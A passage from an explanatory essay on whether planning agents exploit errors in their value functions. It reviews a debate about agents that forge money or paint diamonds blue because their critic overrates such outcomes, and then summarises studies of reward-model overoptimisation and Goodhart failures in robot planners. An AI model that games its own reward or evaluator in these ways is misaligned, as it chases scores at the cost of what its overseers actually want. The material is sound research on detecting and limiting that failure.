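with w starting at zero. For a sound judgement, w should be −1 or lower. But if the agent never came across a forged note in training, the second term was always zero and no reward could have changed w. The value function receives the information about forgery and ignores it. A large neural network is less simple than this, and it may have learned elsewhere that people treat forgery as worthless. Whether it applies that knowledge to its scores is a question about generalisation, and the fact that the information is available doesn't settle it.

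The pessimist appeals to generalisation for the second condition too. An agent that can think of opening a restaurant, working as a programmer or opening a printing shop should be able to think of counterfeiting, which is probably quite similar to running a printing shop. The optimist grants that the agent could think of this plan and much more sophisticated ones. They disagree about whether the agent would be inclined to produce such plans or carry them out.

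The printing shop example shows that the planner can consider counterfeiting, which nobody in the exchange denies. It shows that the planner tends to do so only if the honest and dishonest plans share enough of their steps. Both begin with renting a room, buying a press and learning to print well, and they diverge when the agent decides what to print. Suppose the generator proposes a printing shop 5% of the time and, given a press, proposes forging notes one time in 1,000. The whole forgery plan then has a prior of 1 in 20,000, but an agent that already runs a printing shop is only one unusual step away from forgery. The optimist is right that counterfeiting requires some steps that training never rewarded, but training may have rewarded most of the others.

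The pessimist also gives the example of a person who cares about saving lives and might consider helping people freeze their heads, so that their minds can one day be uploaded into a pleasant computer simulation. By this person's values, uploaded people count as alive. By the standard of evolution, which "trained" those values, the plan is a bizarre error because uploaded people have no genes. The person can think of this plan even though all their experience of saving lives involved ordinary living bodies.

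This is a better argument for tendency than the printing shop, because the person starts from an ordinary goal and nobody asks for a strange plan. It also counters a point the optimist relies on heavily, that training never gives an agent a reason to look for loopholes in its own concepts. The person in the example considers uploading because it seems a good way to save lives, not because they are looking for a loophole. Similarly, an agent could arrive at Liemonds while sincerely trying to get what its value function counts as diamonds. The pessimist later confirms that the argument doesn't require the agent to inspect its own value function.

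But the example gives little evidence of how often this happens. Most people who want to save lives become nurses or give to charity, and those who think of uploading have usually read about it. The example also involves only one planner, which is exceptionally flexible. An agent that learned narrower lessons from its training might never think of such a plan, though it would probably also be less useful.

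### The best of ten thousand faces

The optimist uses an example about images to explain why choosing high scores need not lead to errors. Suppose a program scores how much an image looks like a face. Like many such classifiers, it gives absurdly high scores to some images that look nothing like a face. If we could sample images with probability proportional to the exponential of their scores, we would mostly get those. Suppose instead that we generate 10,000 images with a program trained to produce natural-looking ones, and keep the five with the highest scores. The optimist bets that these would still be faces.

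The pessimist agreed with the prediction, which is plausible but untested. Both sides accept its implication that selecting for a high score does not lead to the highest-scoring error if the generator hardly ever produces that error.

The pessimist then asks how much selection this arrangement can tolerate safely. Selection is commonly measured in bits, with the best of N options counting as log₂N bits. The best of four is two bits, and the best of 10,000 is a little over 13, which the pessimist rounds to 14. If the generator produces a fooling image once in 2ⁿ draws, we can safely use somewhat fewer than n bits. If it produces one in a million draws, n is about 20, and a set of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing a fooling image. Over 100 such sets, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The pessimist allows that n might be so large that this doesn't matter in practice.

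The protection disappears if the classifier's score is added to the generator's training. The generator is then rewarded for raising the score as well as for making natural-looking images, and the pessimist expects it to learn to make fooling images. The face example therefore supports the optimist only for agents whose generator learned mostly from something other than the value function, such as recordings of human work.

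The comparison with faces also makes the optimist's case look stronger than it is. Fooling images often look like static or meaningless patterns, which an image generator has learned to avoid, but a plan to forge money looks like an ordinary plan, with a rented room and a press. A closer parallel would be a mannequin in a shop window. It would look natural in a photograph, so a generator trained on street scenes might produce one quite often, and the classifier might well score it as a face.

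### Diamonds painted blue

In actor–critic training, the critic's scores shape the actor directly. The optimist argues that this is not enough to make the actor pursue the critic's errors. The critic might score "I made counterfeit money" above "I was paid for the task". But the actor responds to features of its situation that led to good scores in the past, rather than running an internal copy of the critic on each plan. If the agent never made counterfeit money in training, the critic never scored that outcome, so the actor couldn't learn from the error.

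The pessimist replied with the example of a critic that overvalues blue diamonds. Each time the actor gets a blue diamond, the critic's score slightly reinforces that behavior, so the actor comes to respond to blueness. If the agent is later in a room with diamonds and blue paint, it might paint the diamonds if it is intelligent and flexible enough.

The blue diamonds show that the agent can reach an overrated outcome by a plan it never practised, provided that training taught it to value some feature of the outcome. The paint is new, but the critic's preference for blue already affected the actor in training. The example therefore doesn't refute the optimist's point about counterfeit money, which concerns an error that never affected training. However, the agent could also reach counterfeit money by a new plan if the actor learned to respond to the banknotes themselves.

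The story about painting diamonds also depends on the critic's error persisting through training. If customers pay the same for blue diamonds as for clear ones, rewards will keep falling short of the critic's predictions, and training will gradually lower its score for blue. The more often the error affects the actor, the more chances training has to correct it. The story is most plausible when the reward favours blue, for instance because the people who give it prefer blue stones without noticing, or when training stops before the critic has improved.

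Correcting the critic may not be enough, however. The pessimist imagines an actor that finds a new error in the critic about once every 100 training steps. While the error lasts, the critic's high scores strengthen the actor's habit of trying odd tricks. People mark the results as bad, and the critic learns to score that trick correctly after about 50 steps. But in this scenario, the correction changes only the critic. The actor's habit stops growing but never shrinks, and about 50 steps later the actor finds another error. This cycle might be enough to sustain the habit.

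The optimist replied that training keeps rewarding diamond-making after the tricks stop earning reward, so trick-finding gradually drives a smaller share of the agent's decisions. That depends on how much training strengthens trick-finding while the tricks work. If diamond-making gains one unit of strength per step, and trick-finding gains three units per step half the time, trick-finding grows faster on average, at one and a half units per step.

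The pessimist's story is weaker where it assumes that people's corrections reach only the critic. In the usual form of actor–critic training, a disappointing reward also makes the actor less likely to repeat the action. The assumption holds only for designs that train the actor purely through the critic's estimates. The pessimist considers changing such designs so that corrections reach the actor too, but expects this to discourage exploration. Both sides agree that if the agent keeps learning on tasks whose results nobody can label, it should not update its other networks while the value function stays fixed.

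### Whether the errors cancel

The pessimist accepts that an actor copies its critic imperfectly, and so will never generate some of the plans that the critic overrates. But the actor's errors and the critic's errors have different causes, so the pessimist sees no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The agent is safe from counterfeits if no plan is both overrated and within the generator's reach, so the errors don't have to cancel exactly. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of overrated plan and each has an independent 1% chance of being within reach. The chance that none is within reach is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance that none is within reach rises to about 99%. If the errors are unrelated, safety therefore depends on how small the generator's reach is compared with the number of errors, and it requires no coincidence when the reach is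 small enough.

But the errors are related, because the generator and the value function learned from the same experience. According to the optimist, the generator mostly proposes plans like those that worked in the past, and the value function is most accurate about those same plans. The value function's errors therefore mostly concern plans the generator seldom proposes. The pessimist's blue diamonds illustrate the opposite relation, in which the generator learns from the value function's scores and comes to propose more of the plans that the value function overrates.

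A planner can often propose both plans that its value function scores accurately and plans that it overrates. If people check the results of most plans, the plans it proposes often will tend to be the ones scored accurately. If the planner learns mostly from the value function's own estimates, overrated plans become more common. Neither side offers measurements of which effect is larger. The pessimist also warns that improving the generator should make it better at finding overrated plans as well as good ones, since the improvement does not specifically remove overrated plans.

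### Turner's case against grader optimisation

DragonGod, another participant, connects the optimist's position with a series of posts on shard theory, including *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*. Shard theory holds that training gives an agent many separate learned influences on its decisions, called shards, and that these, not reward itself, determine what the agent pursues. The optimist says that a person whose diamond shard depends on an imperfect concept of diamonds can still be good at getting diamonds, even though a reputable-looking jeweller might fool them with a fake.

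Alex Turner, who helped develop the theory, uses the term grader optimisation for when an agent aims for a high score from an evaluator rather than for the thing the evaluator measures. The optimist likewise distinguishes an agent trying to get diamonds from one trying to satisfy its diamond shard, and compares the second to trying to convince yourself that you have a million dollars. Someone who wants the money has no reason to do that, and an agent that wants diamonds has no reason to search for plans that merely produce a high score.

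The optimist quotes a comment in which Turner replies to someone who feared that an agent that doesn't look for the highest-scoring plan would lose to a competitor that does. Turner thinks the reverse is true, because an agent that searched all possible inputs to its own evaluation would find the ones that fool it and have to spend further effort protecting itself from them. If he planned this way, he would have to consider the ideas most dangerous to his own judgement without overrating any of them. He thinks it is wiser to leave large parts of the search space unexplored and to choose which plans to think about next.

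The pessimist agreed that nobody should run a search that will kill them if it succeeds, and asked how to write a program that searches sanely. If the designers knew which plans to rule out, they would already be halfway to solving alignment. There is also no reason to expect the plans an agent skips to save time to be the bad ones.

Even skipping plans at random reduces the risk. Suppose 100 of a million possible plans are badly overrated. An agent that considers them all is certain to find one, while an agent that considers 100 at random has only about a 1% chance. But the second agent also misses nearly all of the best genuine plans. Turner's proposal is useful if the agent can learn to skip overrated plans more often than good ones, which is the same assumption about generalisation that the optimist needs.

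The distinction between wanting money and wanting to believe one has it also rules out less than it seems to. It rules out editing the ledger, which the pessimist never predicted, but an agent that values forged notes could still print them.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that something must first select an agent's short list of plans from an enormous number of possible ones. Suppose that training tried a million plans and made the generator more likely to propose those that scored well. The agent then benefits from a large search even if it considers only ten plans when it decides, and it may also inherit errors that the search found. The pessimist similarly argues that an actor trained against a critic until it could not score any higher would behave like an agent that searches for the maximum.

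The optimist answers that a score can shape a system without making the system aim for that score. Another participant gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained heavily to predict text, and says that it doesn't choose the easiest text to predict when asked to select its own training material. Similarly, people don't sit in dark rooms all day, although this would make what they see very easy to predict. These examples count against the idea that training on a score usually produces a system that pursues the score for its own sake. But they don't answer Shah, because a generator can pick up an overrated habit, like the preference for blue, without pursuing scores.

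Byrnes replied to Turner that the conflict remains inside the agent. This fits his model of the brain, in which only thoughts that score well survive, even if the person never wants a high score. An agent with no separate grader can therefore still have one part that generates thoughts selected for scoring well and another whose function is to predict reward accurately.

Turner's argument is a good reason not to build an agent that aims at its evaluator's approval. Shah and Byrnes describe the pressure that remains when designers have avoided building such an agent. How much harm this pressure does depends on how much of the generator's training came from the value function and on how often anything outside the agent corrected the value function's scores.

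### What each argument requires

| Argument | Which claim it supports or disputes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search will find overrated outcomes | Supports choice, and tendency if the search is wide enough | The highest score decides, and the generator gives the counterfeit some chance |
| Nothing reinforced the steps to a counterfeit | Disputes tendency | Honest and counterfeit plans share few steps, and the agent draws few plans |
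| Counterfeiting resembles a printing shop | Supports ability, and tendency only if the last steps are likely enough | The generator combines familiar steps into new plans |
| Someone who wants to save lives thinks of uploading | Supports tendency and choice in people | The agent extends its values to new cases as flexibly as people do |
| The best of 10,000 generated faces are still faces | Disputes tendency | The generator did not learn from the scorer, and errors are rarer than the search is large |
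| The actor paints diamonds blue | Supports tendency and choice | The critic's error affected training and survived it, and the actor can plan new ways to get what it values |
| The generator's gaps will not match the value function's errors | Supports tendency | The gaps and errors are mostly unrelated, and many errors exist |
| Agents should not aim at an evaluator's score | Disputes tendency in agents that aim at something else | Training can give the agent such an aim, and it learns to skip overrated plans more often than good ones |
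| The short list had to come from somewhere, and the conflict remains inside | Supports tendency | High scores shaped the generator, and outside corrections were too few to undo the errors |

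## Measuring how far search exploits errors in the value function

The optimist and the pessimist had no measurements of how often a planner would find plans that its value function overrates, and they disagreed about it. Experiments on language models and simulated robots now provide some measurements by comparing the scores of the plans a search chooses with what those plans turn out to be worth.

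### Why the chosen plan tends to be overrated

Suppose the money-earning agent draws five plans. Its value function overrates some and underrates others, and the errors average zero.

| Plan | True value | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −6 | 44 |
| B | 46 | +2 | 48 |
| C | 40 | +14 | 54 |
| D | 36 | −4 | 32 |
| E | 30 | −6 | 24 |

The agent chooses C, expects 54 and earns 40. A random choice would have earned 40.4 on average. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the value function overrates it, so the error for the chosen plan is usually positive even if the average error across all plans is zero.

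Searching can still be worthwhile. Suppose plans' true values and the errors in their scores are independent, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. On average, half of the amount by which a plan's score exceeds the mean then reflects true value. The best-scoring of 16 plans scores about 25 points above the average plan, and its true value is about 12 points above average. The best-scoring of 10,000 scores about 54 points above average, and its true value is about 27 points above. The larger search overestimates its chosen plan by more, but on average it also finds a better plan.

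The result is different if errors are rare but extreme. Suppose the value function is exact except on one plan in 1,000, and it scores those plans above all others even though they are worth no more than the average plan. A search that draws 16 plans will almost never include one of them, while a search that draws 10,000 almost always will.

| Plans drawn | Distance from the generator, at most | Average gain with bell-shaped errors | Average gain with rare, extreme errors |
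|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 12 | 17 |
| 256 | 4.5 nats | 20 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 27 | About 0 |

As with the 10,000 generated faces, the safe amount of search depends on both the average size of the value function's errors and how they are distributed among the generator's proposals.

The distance in the table is the KL divergence of the selected plans from the generator's. Let u be the share of the generator's plans that score below a given plan. Taking the best of N multiplies that plan's probability by N · uᴺ⁻¹. With N = 256, the top plan becomes 256 times as likely as before, while a plan in the middle of the ranking has practically no chance. The average logarithm of this factor, over the plans the agent ends up choosing, gives the distance:

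KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The distance is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, selection can at most make it always produce the better one, which is a distance of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when every plan is so improbable that N draws will hardly ever repeat one.

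Because of the logarithm, going from 256 draws to 10,000 adds less than 4 nats, which makes large searches look mild. Other measures grow much faster. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of N − 1 − ln N for the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the selected plans back to the generator's. For 256 draws, this limit is about 249 nats, compared with 4.5 in the original direction.

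### Too much optimisation in language models

To measure when optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of many outputs, which would require a lot of human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. They then optimised a language model's outputs against the proxy, using best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the outputs' gold-standard scores.

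The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the outputs kept moving towards what the proxy favoured. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which raising the proxy's score lowers the true one. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = exp(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whatever the constants are. A developer who keeps optimising well past the peak can therefore lose everything that optimisation had gained.

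Best-of-N selection follows a different formula from reinforcement learning, which needs a larger KL distance both to improve the outputs and to spoil them. According to the team's online summary of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, KL distance isn't a reliable way to compare how hard different methods optimise. A KL distance that is safe for one method may therefore be unsafe for another.

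The pessimist warned earlier that a better generator should also be better at finding overrated plans. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones but overoptimised about as much. The gap between proxy and gold scores was similar, and gold scores peaked at a similar KL distance. This is weak evidence against the warning, because the team called its findings on model size very preliminary. The team also tried penalising KL distance during reinforcement learning. The penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked only as a way of stopping earlier.

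The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The same formula fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. How the amount of preference data affects the safe distance remained an open question. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao's team varied the amount but did not derive a law for it, and that later work mostly took the proxy as given.

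### A robot that stops opening drawers

A language model typically produces one answer, but a robot's planner chooses a plan at every step, so it has many more chances to choose one that its value function overrates. Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how this affects a robot's performance in *Goodhart in the Planner*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it.

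Their generator was a policy trained to copy demonstrations. At every step, it supplied a 20-action plan, and the planner added random noise to make 256 variants. The simulator itself predicted the results, so the world model was perfect. A small neural network, the scorer, gave each predicted step a reward, and the sum of these rewards was the plan's score, Ĵ. The planner averaged the variants with weights proportional to exp(Ĵ/λ), as Destrade and colleagues did, and carried out the first action of the result. Gentle search used λ = 3, and hard search used λ = 0.01, which puts nearly all the weight on the top-scored variant.

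The scorer learned from comparisons of two short recordings to give the preferred one a higher total. Crowd workers made the comparisons for a running robot and a hopping robot. For a robot arm, the comparisons were made either by a program that imitated a fallible person or by Bakshi and Bose themselves, who didn't know which recording was which. The table gives the average true return, which the planner had no access to.

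| Method | Running | Hopping | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Gentle search, learned scorer | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, learned scorer | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

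In every column, hard search with the learned scorer did worse than both gentle search and the copied policy alone. The largest drop was 76%, from 898 to 216, on the drawer task. There, the arm opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, while the copied policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. Hard search with the true reward did better than the copied policy on every task except hopping, so the losses on the other tasks came from the scorer. On hopping, hard search did worse than the copied policy even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and the robot often fell later.

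A planner with a learned world model had the same problem. On the drawer-opening task, harder search lowered the return from 842 to 650. With a scorer that evaluated camera images, the planner opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs when it searched hard.

The human labels produced the worst result, although they agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the person had decided, and the scorer trained on them ranked 97% of new pairs correctly. The person had been unable to decide 55 of the 300 pairs. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 out of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, but in none when they kept only the decided pairs in true order. A planner that compares 256 variants of one plan has to identify the best of several similar plans, and the undecided pairs would have supplied the information it needed to do that.

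The failures also differed. With synthetic labels, the arm moved into a corner that appeared in no recording but that the scorer rated highly. With human labels, it pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Bakshi and Bose suggest that in the first case the planner had found states the scorer overrated, while in the second it was pursuing plans that looked good only until the next round of planning. They don't claim to have proven this.

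### Checking the scorer on the planner's own proposals

Developers usually test a scorer on comparisons held out from its training. The drawer scorer with 500 labels judged about 88% of these correctly, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. If scores and returns both follow bell curves, the scorer would order about 52% of pairs of proposals correctly, barely better than chance. The hopping scorer, by contrast, did better on the planner's proposals, where its correlation with true reward was 0.66, than on single steps in the labelled recordings, where it was only 0.08.

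A value function can pass a test on recorded attempts and still give the planner almost no useful guidance. The recordings include both competent and hopeless attempts, which are easy to tell apart, while the planner's variants all start from the same state and differ only by noise.

Search did help on one task, in which the arm had to open a window. The return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, regardless of the number of labels. Most of the states were unlike the labelled recordings even without search, so unfamiliar states don't necessarily make a scorer exploitable. The noise that creates the variants also did less damage on this task than on the others, and the scorer was good enough to make up for that damage.

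Bakshi and Bose also measured how far the planner's weights moved from equal weights. Within each task, the change in true return was close to

ΔJ = a·d − b·d²

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. The running and hopping robots gained up to distances of about 1.2 and 1.0, or 1.4 and 1.0 nats, and then lost. The drawer and plate tasks lost from the start, and the window task gained throughout. On the drawer, the initial slope became positive at about 1,200 labels, which gives a partial answer to the question that Gao's team left open. But 2,000 labels were not enough for the plate, where hard search still cut the return from 977 to 319.

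### When a planner can be sure of a gain

Bakshi and Bose's main theorem asks what a planner can guarantee if it knows only how much its scorer's errors vary. Let Δ̂ be the amount by which the weighted plans beat the average proposal according to the scorer, and Δ the same amount in true return. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ σₑ · s

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors over the proposals, and s measures how unequal the planner's weights are. If the weights are equal, s is zero. If the planner divides its weight evenly among the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1), so choosing the single best of 256 gives about 16.

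The scorer's errors affect the planner's choice only if they vary between proposals. Overrating every proposal by 100 points leaves the ranking unchanged, but if the scorer overrates just one by 100 points, the planner will probably choose it.

The guaranteed gain is Δ̂ − σₑ · s. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 256 plans then scores about 28 above the average, so the guaranteed gain is 28 − 16σₑ, which is positive only if σₑ is below about 1.8. With 10,000 plans, the guaranteed gain is 39 − 100σₑ, so σₑ has to be below about 0.4. Drawing more plans raises the best score slowly but makes the worst possible error much larger.

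A gentler planner can guarantee a gain with a far worse scorer. If it raises each plan's weight slightly in proportion to the plan's score, so that s = 0.3, the estimated gain is 3 and the guaranteed gain is 3 − 0.3σₑ. This is positive for any σₑ below 10, the spread of the scores themselves. The theorem proves that this limit is general. If the errors vary at least as much as the scores, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the planner should not search. If they vary less, the best guarantee comes from the weights

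w = max(0, (Ĵ − c)/λ)

where c is a cutoff and λ is such that λ · s = σₑ. With true returns put on the scorer's scale, the condition for a guaranteed gain is simply that scores and true returns have a positive correlation over the proposals. The proof is short and uses only standard inequalities.

Limiting KL distance gives weaker protection. Moving 1% of the probability to a plan that the generator proposes once in a million draws produces a KL distance of less than 0.1 nats. If the scorer overrates that plan enough, it can account for nearly all of the expected score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty doesn't prevent the harm done by heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme more often than a bell curve allows. Bakshi and Bose credit Huang and colleagues (2025) with showing that a penalty on χ², the square of s, gives guarantees that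 a KL penalty cannot. The theorem builds on that work.

The guarantee is conservative because it is based on the worst pattern of errors for a given spread. At 2,042 states from the experiments, the best guaranteed weights never caused a loss, and their average gain was between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations. Hard search had a larger average gain in 10 of 13 settings, but lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations at its worst state. A robot that plans 150 times in an episode has many chances to reach such a state.

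The theorem also covers only a single choice among proposals, scored over the next 20 steps. On the plate task, these choices still produced a gain on average, and the loss came from later steps.

### What reduced the damage

The value of σₑ isn't known in advance. The disagreement among five trained scorers underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead had 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals ranked by true return and counted how often the scorer ranked each pair the same way. They used the agreement rate to estimate σₑ and set the strength of the search.

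This was the safest fix in the tests. On the drawer and plate tasks, the robot succeeded in every run and kept 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return with synthetic labels. With the scorer trained on human labels, the planner did not search at all and scored 852. But on the window task, the fix was too conservative to achieve all of the available gain.

A deployed robot would need a person to rank the pairs, since nobody would know the true returns. When this was the person whose labels had trained the scorer, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in 5 out of 10 runs. With the other person's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10. If the same person labels the training data and ranks the pairs, the check can miss mistakes that the person and the scorer share.

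Other fixes worked on some tasks and failed on others. Subtracting the disagreement among five scorers from their average score raised the drawer return from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels, but did little with human labels or on the plate task. Using half of the 500 labels on the planner's own trajectories raised the drawer return to 834 by itself, and combining the two fixes raised it to 975, more than the copied policy achieved.

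Simple best-of-N selection did no better at avoiding the problem. With a scorer trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, choosing the best of 16 noisy actions gave 530 on the drawer, compared with 755 for a single noisy action. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every N tested.

All of these results come from simulation, with small networks and mostly 10 runs per condition, and only two people supplied the arm's human labels. Bakshi and Bose used the language model Claude for the derivations, code and text, and say they checked all of it. More fundamentally, their scorer is a learned reward summed over 20 steps and doesn't estimate what comes afterwards, so the experiments don't test a long-term value function.

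### Planners with a learned value function

In *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter*, Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues (2018) used another program's plans to train a network as the value function for a robot that pushes objects across a crowded surface. The data contained the results of the actions that the program had chosen, but not of the alternatives. The network still scored the alternatives, and those scores could be arbitrary and higher than the scores of the chosen actions. The team corrected this by training the network to score the alternatives as if they left the robot a few steps further from its goal.

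More recent studies have measured the problem in TD-MPC2, a robot-control program that predicts three steps and lets a value function estimate the rest:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V(s₃)

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, V still has 97% of its full weight after three steps, so planning three steps ahead hardly reduces the planner's dependence on V. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, compared V's estimates with the returns that the program's policy network actually earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot with 4 controls and 231% too high for a dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 controls, they were 746% too high on one task and 2,159% too high on another.

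Lin and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the planner and the policy network. The planner chooses the actions in training, but the value function learns to predict what would follow if the policy network chose them. If the network favours an action that the planner avoids, the robot never tries it, so no reward corrects the value function if it rates that action too highly.

They illustrate this with a small world that has two endings, one of which the value function overrates. From one starting point, the planner always finds the better ending, so it never visits the overrated one and never corrects its score. From another starting point, it relies on that score and goes to the worse ending. An agent that simply moved towards the highest value would have visited the overrated ending early and corrected its estimate. Rejecting a plan can therefore leave an error uncorrected that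 affects later choices.

*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo et al., 2026) describes a related problem in some of TD-MPC2's successors. These programs replan from remembered states and train the policy network to copy the new plans. The robot never carries out those plans, so no reward corrects the errors they exploit.

Lin's figures concern the policy network, so they don't show how wrong the value function is about the planner's behaviour. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, a program that learns to predict what happens next but doesn't otherwise plan. The value function then overestimated the returns in nearly every task. In the task-by-task comparison, performance improved only for a simulated ant, where the overestimation was lowest.

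Errors in the world model don't explain the difference. MR.Q's predictions were about as accurate as those of TD-MPC2, which usually benefits from the same planner. TD-MPC2 overestimated values less, but its overestimation remained high in the tasks where it did better without planning. This correlation across tasks doesn't by itself establish that overestimation caused the losses.

Chang and colleagues ran a further experiment that gives better evidence of cause. They trained ten value functions and used the lowest of the ten estimates wherever the program evaluated its policy network's actions. The table gives average scores on four groups of tasks, each with its own scale.

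| Program | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoids without hands | Humanoids with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q without a planner | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with the planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Planner with the lowest of ten estimates | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The new program also differed in a few settings, but giving it only two value functions lowered the Gym score by 0.63. In the most relevant test, training still used the lowest estimate, but the planner used the average of all ten. This lowered the Gym score by 0.33 and the score for humanoids with hands by 0.19, with little change in the other groups. At least on those tasks, the planner seems to do harm by selecting plans that some of the value functions overrate. But the planner's choices also determine what the program learns from next, so the test doesn't isolate the effect on a single decision.

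To attribute an overestimate to search, one has to compare planners that use the same value function, or vary how hard one of them searches, because the value function may overestimate returns for other reasons. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for several planners on a simulated navigation task. With plans of 10 steps, predicted returns exceeded actual returns by between 2.05 and 2.19 points for every planner. The overestimate was no larger for a planner that combined gradients with sampling than for one that used sampling alone. Some overestimation was expected because the value function's training favoured the better outcomes in the data.

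Value functions can also underestimate good plans. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value function on the actions of a stronger program that had learned to make a simulated dog run. A version trained without planning scored these actions much too low and nearly the same in every episode, since it had never experienced such high returns. A version trained with planning still underestimated them, but by much less. In this case, planning had exposed the agent to better plans, which improved its value function.

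If the world model is flawed, a planner may choose badly even with a reward function that scores every real situation correctly. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, gives the example of a video game in which hitting the centre of a target earns 20 points. The world model predicts a garbled image of the hit that could never appear in the game, so a reward function can be correct for every real image and still give this one any score. In Talvitie's experiments, planners using such a reward function could fail badly, while training the reward function on the flawed model's predicted images could restore good performance.

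## Telling a plan never proposed from a plan wrongly scored

A planner that misses a good plan behaves the same way whether its generator never proposed the plan or its value function scored it too low. To find out which happened, we can add the plan to the candidates by hand and let the planner choose again. If it picks the added plan, the generator had failed to propose it. If it picks a different one, the value function scored the added plan too low, and a better generator alone would not have led the planner to choose it.

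Suppose the money-earning agent takes the translation job, which it scores at 15, and never buys the $10 licence that would have led to a $50 job. The designers write out the whole licence plan and have the agent score it. If the score is 40, the agent never put the plan together but would have chosen it if it had. If the score is 5, the agent would have rejected the plan even if it had put it together.

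Designers can test bad plans in the same way, by inserting the ledger edit and the banknote plan into a search that produced neither. The ledger edit scores −20 and loses, so the agent would probably still reject it if its generator began to propose it. The banknote plan scores high and wins. The agent has avoided forging money so far only because its generator never proposed it, and a larger search could do so.

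The insertion test doesn't measure how often the generator proposes a plan, so the designers also have to look through the agent's own candidates.

| | Wins when inserted | Loses when inserted |
|---|---|---|
| **Among the agent's own candidates** | The agent chooses the plan. | The agent considers the plan and rejects it. |
| **Not among them** | The agent would choose the plan if it came up. | The agent doesn't propose the plan and would reject it. |

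The generator doesn't propose a good plan in the bottom right cell, and the value function would score it too low, so repairing the generator alone won't help. The generator and the value function also both keep the planner from choosing bad plans in that cell.

A tree search can miss a good plan because of bad scoring even if the whole plan wins when inserted, since the search may have dropped the plan's first steps, such as buying the licence, after scoring them too low. The designers can find this error by inserting the plan one step at a time and noting where the search drops it.

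### A procedure for planners that predict images

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops the insertion test into a procedure for planners that use visual world models. It takes the idea from machine translation, where researchers score a reference translation with the program's own model to find out whether the program missed it or would have ranked it below its own translation.

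Their planners receive an image of the goal. Like the planner that Destrade and colleagues built, they score a plan by the distance between the predicted description of the scene and the description of the goal, and a smaller distance is better. In the basic version, the planner draws 300 plans at random, keeps the 10 with the smallest distances, draws 300 more around those, and continues for 30 rounds, which makes 9,000 plans. The distance measure is fixed, although it is applied to a learned prediction, so these experiments test scoring in general but not a value function that estimates long-term reward.

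For most tasks, the team replayed a short piece of a recorded demonstration and used its final image as the goal. The recorded actions are then a known solution. Let c be the planner's cost, ā the known solution and C the set of candidates. After a failed attempt, the team called it a search failure if

c(ā) < min c(a) over all a in C

and a scoring failure otherwise. In a search failure, the planner would have chosen the known solution if it had been among the candidates.

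| Task | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Getting past a wall through a door | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Handling objects with a robot arm | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
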